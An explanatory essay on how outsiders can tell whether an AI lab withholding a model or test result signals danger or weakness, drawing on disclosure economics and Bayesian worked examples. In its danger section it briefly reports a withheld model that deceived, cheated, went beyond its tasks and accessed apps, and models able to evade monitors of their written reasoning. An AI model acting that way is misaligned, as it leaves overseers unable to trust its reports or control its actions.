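# When withholding a frontier AI model signals danger and when it signals weakness

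## What AI labs withhold and who has to interpret it

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sometimes withhold what they have, either by not releasing a model or by not publishing a result. A lab may keep a finished model for its own staff, offer it to a handful of organisations, or sell it to the public but leave some test results unpublished. Outsiders then have to guess the reason. The standard answer from economists who study voluntary disclosure is to assume bad news, since anyone with good news would have shared it. But for an AI model, bad news could mean either that it is worse than people hoped or that it is too dangerous to release.

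In 2026, AI labs withheld models for both weakness and danger. Meta postponed a model codenamed Avocado from mid-March to May at the earliest after it trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*. OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standard, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only because people talked to journalists and OpenAI then made a statement; otherwise, they would know only that two expected models had not arrived.

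The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. California's 2025 law SB 53 instead defines a frontier model by computing power, as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA).

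### Four ways to withhold

Silence here means withholding a model without announcing the decision. Outsiders can notice silence and learn from it only if they had some reason to expect a model, such as having heard its name or knowing how often the lab usually releases one. Meta's earlier flagship, Behemoth, was a partial case. Outsiders knew the name, but Meta never publicly committed to a release date, and it did not comment when Fortune (2025) covered the slipping schedule.

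A silent lab may also be using the model heavily. Internal deployment is a lab's use of an unreleased model for its own work, as opposed to a model still under development. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders can learn about a model on the market whatever its maker does, because users report problems, researchers run analyses, and competitors test it. Unless something leaks, outsiders learn about internal use only when the company decides to tell them.

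Announced withholding means saying publicly that a model exists and that the lab will not release it, usually with a reason. A lab can go from silence to announced withholding within a day. OpenAI confirmed its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. An announced delay also counts as withholding while it lasts. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of that model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, saying that it "cannot rule out" a critical level of hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The release began less than four weeks later.

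Some models are released only to selected partners, at least at first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. GPT-6 Astra also went first to a limited set of organisations, but paying subscribers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A partner release can therefore be a short delay before wider access or a restriction that keeps most people out. In both cases, the partners find out for themselves how good the model is, while everyone else depends on what the lab and the partners choose to disclose. However, a partner with a reputation to protect is unlikely to endorse a weak model.

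Finally, a lab can release a model to everyone but withhold test results. Labs usually publish these results in a system card, which reports a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and covers weapons-related biology and chemistry, hacking, the model's conduct, and ordinary benchmark scores. By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have run evaluations internally but gave no details.

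When a lab sells a model but does not publish some test results, outsiders face a different problem than when it withholds the model itself. Anyone can try a model that is on sale, so the lab cannot hide weakness for long. Danger is much harder to check from outside, since few customers are equipped to find out whether a chatbot would help someone grow a pathogen. Outsiders also may not know whether the lab is withholding a bad result or never ran the test, in which case their complaint is about the lack of testing.

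### Danger and weakness

A model is weak if it performs worse than rivals' models or worse than outsiders expected. It is dangerous if it could do serious harm, which can happen in two ways.

One route to danger is misuse. Labs gauge it with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how far a model could help somebody cause serious harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what labs report about these tests and lists subjects such as chemistry, cybersecurity, and knowledge useful for making bioweapons. Labs often set thresholds for the results. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking, for example, applies to a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

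The other route is misalignment, where a model uses its capabilities against people's intentions. GPT-6.1 Astra had this problem. It showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond the tasks it was given. A model that can misbehave may not be inclined to, so tests of ability and inclination can give different results. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. But it found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions.

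The reason a lab withholds a model matters when judging the lab's progress. A model that crosses a hacking threshold must be good at finding flaws in software, so that danger is also evidence of strength. Misalignment is not, because a mediocre model can deceive its testers too. GPT-6.1 Astra does seem to have been strong, though. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes expectations of a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

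Weakness also depends on competition much more than danger does. A model can suddenly become weak because a rival has released a better one, even though the model itself hasn't changed. It can still help a hacker as much as before, but it adds less to the world's total danger if hackers can get equal help elsewhere.

A model can be both weak and dangerous. California's legislators warned in the findings of SB 53 that models "behind the frontier" may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. A lab with such a model has two reasons to withhold it, and would probably prefer to cite the danger because that is more flattering.

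A lab may also withhold a model that is neither dangerous nor weak. The model may be too expensive to run for the lab to recover the cost at any price, or a government may have told the lab to wait. Labs sometimes release models despite possible dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers could not rule out that new models might help novices develop biological weapons, but released them with additional safeguards.

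### Who is trying to interpret it

Customers want to know whether to wait for the lab's next model or buy from somebody else. They also want to know whether what they already use is safe to connect to their own systems, but they often have little information about this. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, safety evaluations had been disclosed for only four.

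Investors want to know whether they will get their money back. When Meta delayed Behemoth, its flagship model, it was planning about $72 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it for AI, and the delay raised doubts about where that money was going. A danger warning is harder for investors to price because it suggests a powerful product but also delays and trouble with governments. Anthropic's own backers disagreed about such warnings in August 2026. Some wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone his down, while Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites another who called them credible. The disagreement had financial stakes because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that month.

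Rival labs want to know how far ahead or behind they are, and whether to bring forward their next training run. They care about the reason for a delay mainly because it helps them judge this.

Regulators care about harm, so they need to know what a model could do, whether the lab has it under control, and whether staff are already using it internally. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, let alone what those systems can do. Safety regulators have little interest in a model that is merely disappointing, so the mistake they need to avoid is taking a dangerous model for a weak one.

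Defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software and the security teams of companies that run it, want to know which flaws the model found and how long they have before attackers get a similar tool. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. Defenders don't need to know which lab is ahead, because a patch works equally well whichever lab found the flaw.

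A public statement reaches all of these people at once, even if the lab meant it for only some of them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents an economic model in which the same warning prompts defenders to patch and leads a competitor to suspect that the lab has pulled ahead.

### Reasoning from a missing model

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. It combines a prior, the probability someone gave each possibility beforehand, with an estimate of how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. The result is a posterior, the updated probability of each possibility.

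Take some invented numbers. Imagine 100 cases in which outsiders expect a model by a certain date. In 70 of them the model is fine, in 20 it is weak, and in 10 it is dangerous (leaving aside models that are both). Suppose labs miss the date with 10% of the fine models, because of running costs or ordinary slippage, with 60% of the weak ones and with 80% of the dangerous ones. That makes 7 + 12 + 8 = 27 missing models. An outsider who knows only that a model is missing should therefore put the probability of danger at

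P(danger | missing) = (0.80 × 0.10) / 0.27 ≈ 30%.

The probability of danger is now three times its prior of 10%, so the missing date is evidence of danger. It is also evidence of weakness, whose probability rises from 20% to 44% (12 of 27). Labs in this example are more likely to hold back a dangerous model than a weak one, but weakness remains the better guess because weak models are more common to begin with.

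The lab might say that the model is too dangerous to release. If all 27 labs would say the same, the probability of danger stays at 30%. Economists call a claim like this cheap talk, because making it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing, but a lab with a disappointing model has an obvious reason to say the model is dangerous instead.

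A costly signal is more convincing because it is an action that would not benefit a sender whose claim was false. Suppose the lab lends the model to well-known security teams for several months. If the model were weak, the teams would discover it and the lab would lose their goodwill, so few labs with weak models would try it. If six of the eight labs with dangerous models do this, along with one of the twelve with weak models and none of the others, the probability that a lab making such a loan has a dangerous model is 6/7, or about 86%. Keeping the model off the market does not work this way on its own, because labs with weak models give up the least in lost sales.

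The other remedy is verifiable disclosure, in which outsiders can check what the lab says, so it can stay silent but cannot lie. For example, if a lab reveals a previously unknown software flaw, the software's maintainers can confirm that it exists. Much of what labs publish is harder to check. The research institute Simula observed in *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some headline results in a later Anthropic system card depend on internal testing methods or on configurations that the public cannot use. The law can partly make up for this. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which, as worded, covers exaggerating danger as well as concealing it. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it does not stop a lab from withholding a disappointing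 benchmark score.

The withholding rates are the weak point in this arithmetic, because nobody outside the labs knows how often they hold back weak models or dangerous ones. The rates can also change, since labs consider how people will react when they decide whether to disclose something. In Ding's model, the labs with the most valuable lead are the ones that most often keep a dangerous finding to themselves, because they have the most to lose from a rival's pursuit. A sensible rival takes this into account when it hears a warning. Any estimate of what a missing model means therefore depends on why labs with different kinds of news would speak or stay quiet. The question is when those reasons make danger a better explanation than weakness for a withheld model or result.

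## Why silence usually counts as bad news, and what stops it

That example used made-up withholding rates. Economists who study disclosure instead derive the rates by asking whether a lab would gain from sharing each kind of news. In the simplest case, every lab except the one with the worst news shares what it has, so outsiders can infer the worst from silence. Economists call this unraveling, and it happens only if outsiders can verify what labs disclose, so that labs cannot lie.

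### How silence unravels

Suppose a lab has run a benchmark on its new model, and the score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The lab can publish the score or stay silent. Outsiders value the model at its published score or, if the lab stays silent, at the average of the scores they think a silent lab might have. The lab wants the highest valuation it can get.

If labs stayed silent whatever they scored, outsiders would rate a silent lab at 60, the average of the five possible scores (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100). A lab with 80 or 100 would then do better by publishing. Once outsiders expect that, they infer that a silent lab scored 20, 40 or 60, and they lower their rating to 40. A lab with 60 then does better by publishing too, and the same reasoning leads a lab with 40 to publish, so only labs with 20 stay silent.

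| Scores that could still be behind silence | Value of silence | Scores that gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | none |

A lab with 20 gets the same valuation either way, so it may as well stay silent. The rounds are steps in reasoning and take no time, so a lab with 40 that has followed the argument publishes straight away.

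The argument also works when scores can take any value. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then wants to reveal theirs, so the average among those still silent falls to 2.45, and this repeats until it reaches 2.0.

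Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, worked out an early version of this argument for company takeovers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised it to any seller who knows more than the buyers do. In his example, a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller may be vague about the number but may not overstate it. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. By the same reasoning, if a lab will say only that its new model beats the old one, outsiders should assume that it barely does.

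Grossman chose a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. The result holds even then, so a lab with no close rival would still have to publish if the other conditions held.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a proof that doesn't need the rounds. In the benchmark, a lab can always publish its exact score, so it never has to accept a valuation below that score. Outsiders who understand how labs behave may be wrong about one lab, but they are right on average, so their valuations must average 60, as the true scores do. If no lab is valued below its score and the two averages are equal, no lab can be valued above its score either, so labs gain nothing by hiding their scores.

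### What the argument takes for granted

The proof needs five conditions. Outsiders must know that the lab has the information. Publishing must be free, and outsiders must be able to check what the lab publishes. All labs must want to look better on a single scale that everybody knows. Finally, outsiders must assume the worst about anything missing.

A standard benchmark for a model already on sale nearly meets all of these conditions. The lab has almost certainly run it, publishing the score takes almost no money or effort, customers can rerun the test, and a higher score is better. If a lab leaves the benchmark out of its launch announcement, the natural explanation is a poor score.

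However, a lab may leave out results just because readers have limited time. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. So if a lab has run twenty benchmarks and readers will look at five, they should expect to see its best five. If the model is level with its rivals on the weakest of those, readers should assume it is level or behind on the other fifteen.

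The buyer in Milgrom's model knows how many pieces of data there are, so the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom suggested that a more realistic model would make that number uncertain and impossible to check, but he left the idea to others.

He described the attitude of his buyers as "extreme skepticism". Experiments can test whether real customers and investors are that suspicious. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists known obstacles to unraveling, including naive receivers, disclosure costs, and doubt about whether the sender has any evidence. The last two can keep information hidden even when everyone is perfectly sceptical.

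### When disclosure is costly

According to Smith, Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 stopped the unraveling by adding a fixed cost of disclosure. Let scores be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and let publishing cost a lab the equivalent of 10 points. A lab with score x is left with x − 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent along with every lab that scored lower, outsiders value it at the average of the scores from 0 to x, which is x/2. The lab on the borderline is indifferent between the two:

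x − 10 = x/2, so x = 20.

Labs with scores below 20 stay silent, and outsiders value a silent lab at 10. A lab with a score of 15 knows this is too low, but publishing would leave it with only 5 after the cost, so it stays silent.

In this example, the threshold for publishing is always twice the cost of disclosure, and the value outsiders place on a silent lab equals that cost. At a cost of 30, labs scoring below 60 stay silent, and outsiders value them at 30. At a cost of 50, no lab publishes, so outsiders learn nothing from silence and value every lab at the overall average. The higher outsiders believe the cost of disclosure is, the less they should hold silence against a lab.

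AI labs do have disclosure costs. The details of a test can show rivals how the lab trained its model or show attackers what to try, and writing the system card takes staff time. The embarrassment of a low score isn't a disclosure cost, because the calculation already includes the lower valuation that the lab is trying to avoid by staying silent. A lab that cites disclosure costs to explain its silence needs to identify some harm that publishing would do even if the result were good.

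The cost of disclosure is a poor reason to withhold a single number, because a lab can usually publish a score without describing how the model achieved it, or report that a model crossed a danger threshold without publishing the instructions it produced. Verrecchia's argument applies better to the full report of a dangerous-capability test, where the details that make the result believable also make it risky to share.

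Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later result that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because hiding precise information hurts them more. A result on an established benchmark should therefore be harder to withhold than a rough impression from internal testing.

Smith adds that, on average, firms in this model would be better off if they could commit never to disclose. In the example, 80% of labs lose 10 points by publishing, so a lab that doesn't yet know its score can expect to end up with 42, although the average score is 50. Outsiders value the labs correctly on average whatever gets published, so the labs as a group gain nothing to offset this loss. Others may still benefit if what a lab gives away is useful to them. The meaning of a lab's silence therefore depends on when the lab decided on it. If a lab had no results of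 a certain kind when it decided never to publish them, following that policy reveals nothing about the results it gets later. Withholding a result that the lab would normally publish is much more suspicious.

### When the lab may have nothing to disclose

Costs can't explain everything that firms withhold. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, when disclosing it would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this into a model in which investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no information, and managers disclose only some of what they know.

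Suppose a lab has a score with probability p, and that publishing is free. A lab without a score has no way to prove that it has none. Call the threshold t, so that labs with scores below t hide them. Two groups are then silent. A fraction 1 − p of all labs have no score yet, and their models are worth 50 on average. Another fraction, p × t/100, are hiding scores that average t/2. Outsiders value silence at the average over both groups:

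value of silence = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t/100].

A lab with a score of exactly t is indifferent, so the value of silence must equal t. Writing s for t/100 and multiplying out gives

p·s² + 2(1 − p)·s − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = 100·√(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

At p = 0.75, the square root of 1 − p is 0.5, so t = 100 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 33.3. Out of 100 labs, 25 have no score and another 25 are hiding a score below 33.3. Half of the silent labs therefore have nothing to hide, and outsiders can't tell them apart from the other half. Smith notes that outsiders in this kind of model already hold the lowest opinion of silence that any pattern of withholding could justify. With p at 0.75, no such pattern could bring the average silent lab below 33.3.

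The cover gets thinner as outsiders become more confident that the lab has something.

| Probability that the lab has a score | Scores that stay hidden | Labs that stay silent | Silent labs that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | below 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | below 16.7 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | below 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

At 100% the unraveling is complete again. This is why evidence that a lab has a finished model makes its silence more damning. Such evidence might be a leaked name, a release date that has passed, or an executive's remark that training is done. Fewer labs will stay silent when there is such evidence, but those that do are more likely to be hiding something, and what they are hiding is worse. Dye also finds, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that the threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to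 be informed.

The evidence can also arrive after the lab has chosen silence. Suppose outsiders put p at 0.75 and value a silent lab at 33.3, and then a leak proves that it has a score. They now know the score is below 33.3, so their valuation halves to 16.7. If the true score is 25, the lab now has a reason to publish, and the unraveling starts again among the labs that had stayed silent. Kwon describes a similar pattern in companies. When investors learn bad news for themselves and managers then reveal that things are less bad than feared, the disclosure shows that the managers had been withholding the information.

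Meta's silence about Behemoth was therefore more informative than its silence about a model nobody had heard of. xAI's position on Grok 4 was worse because it claimed to have run safety evaluations internally, so it could no longer let outsiders suppose that it had no results to publish. If the claim was true, a sceptic should have assumed that the results were poor unless publishing them would have harmed xAI substantially in some other way.

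It is easy to apply this argument to the wrong piece of information, however. A leak that proves a model exists does not prove that the lab has finished its safety tests, let alone that it has run any particular one. Outsiders may be 99% sure about the model and only 50% sure about the test, in which case the missing test result deserves the milder reading. (A lab can also choose not to test, which the model rules out by making p a matter of luck.)

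Smith points out that the uninformed group can include managers who have information but don't care about the share price, or who can't prove what they know. Both kinds exist among AI labs. A lab that makes its money by using a model internally may care little about what outsiders think. Another lab's results may depend on private test methods, so publishing them would convince nobody. If outsiders think such labs are common, they should use a lower p even when they are sure the model exists.

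Smith's rule of thumb is to attribute silence to the cost of disclosure when the firm clearly has the information, and to outsiders' uncertainty when disclosure would cost little and they don't know whether the firm has any information. By that rule, Verrecchia's model, which relies on disclosure costs, suits details missing from the system card of a released AI model, while Dye's, which relies on uncertainty, suits AI models that outsiders only suspect exist.

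The two models also give different results when outsiders become less sure of what to expect, as they might when AI progress speeds up. Suppose the range of possible scores doubles to 0–200. With a fixed cost of 10, the threshold stays at 20, so the share of labs that hide their scores falls from 20% to 10%. In Dye's model the threshold also doubles, so the same share of labs stays silent.

### Treating every obstacle as a cost

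A disclosure cost and doubt about whether the lab has a score can operate together. With a cost of 10 points and a 75% chance that the lab has a score, the lab discloses only scores above about 44. That threshold is 20 with the cost alone and 33.3 with the doubt alone.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that Verrecchia's and Dye's models are special cases of one framework, in which each firm knows its own disclosure cost and outsiders can only guess at it. If the cost is always zero, unraveling is complete. If it is the same positive number for every firm, the result is Verrecchia's model. In Dye's model, the cost is zero for firms that have information and infinite for firms that don't, since they have nothing to disclose. Mandatory disclosure corresponds to an infinitely negative cost, because the firm discloses whatever its news.

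The framework also includes costs that depend on the news, which can have quite different effects from fixed ones. Suppose publishing takes away a quarter of a lab's score, perhaps because better results reveal more to rivals. The borderline lab, with score x, then has 3x/4 if it publishes and x/2 if it doesn't. Publishing is better at every score above zero, so nothing stays hidden, even though the average cost is 12.5 points, more than the fixed cost of 10 that kept a fifth of the scores secret. Weak labs can't stay hidden because they lose so few points by publishing. But if publishing takes away 60% of the score, all the labs can stay silent, since even a lab with a score of 100 would have 40 if it published and 50 if it didn't.

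Bertomeu and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to correct a common belief among accounting researchers that any disclosure cost leads to some withholding. Even a fixed cost may not do so if very bad news is common enough. In the uniform example, the gap between a lab's score and the average of all lower scores shrinks towards zero at the bottom of the scale, so for the weakest labs, proving their score isn't worth 10 points. With a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than the familiar bell curve, the gap never shrinks below a certain size. However bad a firm's news is, the firm will therefore pay any cost smaller than that minimum gap to show that its news isn't even worse. The same could apply to safety results. If silence might mean a catastrophic flaw, even a lab with a mediocre result has good reason to pay to rule that out.

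The theory doesn't always give a single value for silence. In one example from Bertomeu and colleagues, with a fixed cost of 3 and two overlapping groups of firms, silence could be worth about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. Each value is self-consistent because outsiders' opinion of silence affects which firms stay silent. If the opinion is high, good firms can stay silent too, which justifies it; if it is low, good firms speak up and only poor ones stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the most generous reading should survive, because every silent firm would like to persuade investors to adopt it. Still, two industries with identical costs could end up with different conventions about what silence means, and AI labs are too new to have settled on one.

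They also estimated disclosure costs from 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could have issued earnings forecasts. If all firms had the same cost, none would publish news below a certain point, but companies often forecast earnings well below what analysts expected, so costs have to vary a lot to fit the data. The estimated average was 1.77 and the standard deviation was 4.04, both measured in standard deviations of actual earnings per share. Taken literally, this means that about a third of firms have a negative cost and gain from disclosing even before any effect on the share price. Smith suggests that these firms may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet. The estimates assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the same data fit a range of costs.

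The downside of publishing a safety result is probably greater when the result is worse, because the worst results tend to contain the details most useful to attackers. That makes the numbers a poor guide to AI. But the downside probably varies at least as much among labs as among ordinary companies, and on this theory a published bad result may reflect how much a lab values candour more than how its results compare with those of silent labs.

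### When outsiders have only a few choices

Unraveling happens step by step, and each step requires a slightly better score to get a slightly better response. An investor can respond this way by paying a little more for a share, but a customer can only sign a contract or not. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the customer will sign if the expected score is at least 45. If every lab is silent, the expected score is 50, so the customer signs. Even a lab with a perfect score gains nothing by proving it, so all the labs can stay silent.

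Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study this problem in general. In the simplest version of their example, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the buyer wants an expected quality of at least 75. The average is only 50, so the buyer won't buy if every seller stays silent. But a seller whose quality is at least 50 can prove that and reveal nothing more. The buyer then expects 75 on average and buys. Products between 50 and 75 sell, which they wouldn't under full disclosure, and sellers above 75 lose nothing because they sell either way. The chance of a sale is 50%, compared with 25% under full disclosure.

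With three options, a single group can combine separate ranges of quality. If the buyer can also choose a basic version that earns the seller half as much, the seller does best by grouping products of quality 25 to 31 with those above 69 and putting those in between in a separate group. No lab would word an announcement that way, but the example shows that vagueness can hide quite poor models among the best ones, which never happens when buyers respond to every small improvement.

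Coarse choices make it possible for silence to last, but full disclosure also remains possible in all these cases. If the customer above started to treat silence as a score of zero, labs would have to publish again.

How far this protects AI labs depends on their audience. A regulator who can only allow or block a release faces a yes-or-no decision, as does a maintainer deciding whether to patch now. Share prices, however, can reflect small changes in investors' expectations. Since a public statement reaches all of these audiences, a lab about to sell shares has a reason to publish a good score even if its customers would have signed without it. A lab can stay silent most easily when everyone it cares about faces a yes-or-no decision.

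### When better news is not always welcome

The remaining condition is that every lab wants to look better and everyone agrees on what better means. Ali and colleagues study cases where looking better doesn't help. If a buyer proves to a monopolist how much she values a product, the monopolist will charge her exactly that much, so she gains nothing from full disclosure. A lab that depends on a single chip supplier would be in the same position if it proved how valuable its next model would be. Ali and colleagues show that in such settings almost any amount of disclosure can persist, from everything to nothing, and silence is no longer a sign of the worst news.

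A strong lab may also hold back good news because announcing it can make the lab look weak. To (2005) considers receivers who have some information of their own about the sender. Among senders with the same piece of good news, the weakest gains the most from announcing it, so the announcement can count against whoever makes it. The paper tests this by looking at whether academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and on course syllabi. A leading lab might likewise leave out a benchmark that everyone assumes its model passes, while a newcomer would put the result in its headline. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad news when it comes from a lab that people already expect to be strong.

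People disagree about whether a high score for a dangerous capability is good. A high score on a hacking test appeals to a security company that wants to find flaws in its own software, but it alarms a regulator. If the lab doesn't publish the score and everyone assumes the worst, an investor will conclude that the model is bad at hacking, while a regulator will conclude that it is very good at it.

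## Telling danger from weakness when one silence can mean either

The investor and the regulator cannot both be right about the same hacking score. They could ask whether the withheld model is more likely to be dangerous or weak, rather than each assuming the outcome they fear most. Under Bayes' rule, they would compare two products. The first is the prior probability that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the probability that the lab would withhold a dangerous model. The second is the same calculation for a weak model.

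### When danger is the likelier explanation

A withheld model is more likely to be dangerous than weak when

P(dangerous) × P(withhold | dangerous) > P(weak) × P(withhold | weak).

To judge whether a withheld model is more likely to be dangerous or weak, outsiders can compare the share of a lab's models that are both dangerous and withheld with the share that are both weak and withheld. They don't need to know how often the lab withholds models that are neither dangerous nor weak, because that affects both explanations equally.

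Two hypothetical labs show how much the answer can vary. Lab A often trails its rivals, while Lab B usually leads and works close to the limits of what is safe to release. For simplicity, no model at either lab is both weak and dangerous.

| | Weak | Strong and safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A: share of its models | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Lab A: how often it withholds them | 60% | 10% | 40% |
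| Lab A: probability once a model is withheld | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Lab B: share of its models | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Lab B: how often it withholds them | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| Lab B: probability once a model is withheld | 18% | 9% | 73% |

Out of 100 models, Lab A withholds 30 weak ones, 4 strong, safe ones and 4 dangerous ones, so weakness accounts for 30 of the 38. Lab B withholds 9 weak models, 4 or 5 strong, safe ones and 36 dangerous ones.

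The difference in what the labs build matters much more here than the difference in how they treat dangerous models. If Lab A adopted Lab B's strict policy, the probability that a withheld model was dangerous would rise only to 21%, and the probability that it was weak would still be 70%. If Lab B adopted Lab A's looser policy, a withheld model would still be more likely to be dangerous (54%) than weak (31%). Even if Lab A withheld every dangerous model it made, it would still withhold three weak models for each dangerous one.

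Outsiders should therefore consider the lab's record and its position relative to rivals before its safety policy. The policy determines whether danger or weakness is the more likely explanation only when weak models and dangerous models are about equally common.

Withholding is a less reliable sign of danger when a lab releases dangerous models anyway. Suppose Lab B becomes careless and withholds only 10% of its dangerous models. The chance that a withheld model is dangerous then falls to 23%, compared with 40% for all its models, while the dangerous share of the models it releases rises from 8% to 44%. A regulator who investigates only withheld models would therefore become less concerned about Lab B even though it was releasing more dangerous models.

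Withholding is evidence of danger only if a lab withholds dangerous models more often than it withholds models in general. Lab A withholds 40% of its dangerous models and 38% of all its models, so learning that it withheld a model raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to just 10.5%.

A regulator should sometimes act on the less likely explanation. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as investigating needlessly, the regulator should investigate whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Lab A is above that threshold, but it was already above it before its model failed to appear. So the reason to investigate Lab A is the kind of model it builds, and its silence adds almost nothing to the case.

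### Why outsiders need a worst type to assume

These withholding rates are still invented. Unraveling would replace them with rates derived from the labs' incentives, but it works only if outsiders can assume a worst type, a kind of lab that no other lab would want to be mistaken for. For a benchmark score, the worst type is the lab with the lowest score.

*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gave sufficient conditions for everyone to disclose everything, and examples where they don't. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extended the result to some situations where senders want to push the audience in different directions. The extension depends on the audience attributing a vague message to a type that none of the other possible senders would want to pass for.

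*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) represents this idea as a diagram of every type of sender, with an arrow from one type to another if the first would gain by passing for the second. A worst type in a group is one that no arrow from within the group points to. Every possible group of types has a worst type if and only if the arrows never form a loop.

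AI labs could form such a loop. A lab with a weak model might mainly need investors and want to pass for a lab with a dangerous model, which at least sounds powerful. A lab with a dangerous model might mainly fear regulators and want its model to pass for strong and safe. A lab whose model really is strong and safe may have a comfortable lead and want its rivals to think it is weak so that they don't hurry. In that case, no single assumption about silence would lead all three labs to disclose. If outsiders assume that silence means weakness, the strong, safe lab will stay silent. If they assume danger, the weak lab will stay silent, and if they assume the model is strong and safe, the dangerous lab will.

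The loop depends on the labs caring about different audiences. If they all weighted investors, regulators and rivals the same way, they would agree on which reputation was worst, though outsiders would still have to know which one it was. A lab about to sell shares may rank the reputations differently from one waiting for government approval. Ordinary companies have the same problem. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) mentions that high profits can impress investors but also encourage a competitor, so it isn't clear whether they count as good news.

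In Hagenbach and colleagues' analysis, everyone has to draw the same conclusion about a sender who unexpectedly holds something back. This rules out investors assuming weakness while regulators assume danger, a combination that would put pressure on every lab. Investors and regulators may fear different things, which affects how they should act on a belief but gives them no reason to hold different beliefs. They can reasonably disagree if they have different information, for example because a regulator has seen confidential test results.

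Even when outsiders could settle on a worst type, the choice may be arbitrary. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives the example of a centrist incumbent who knows whether conditions favour a left-wing or a right-wing challenger. Voters would benefit most from the challenger who suits the conditions, but the incumbent would give them 90% as much in either case. If he reveals what he knows, he loses to that challenger. If he says nothing and voters still think both cases are equally likely, he wins.

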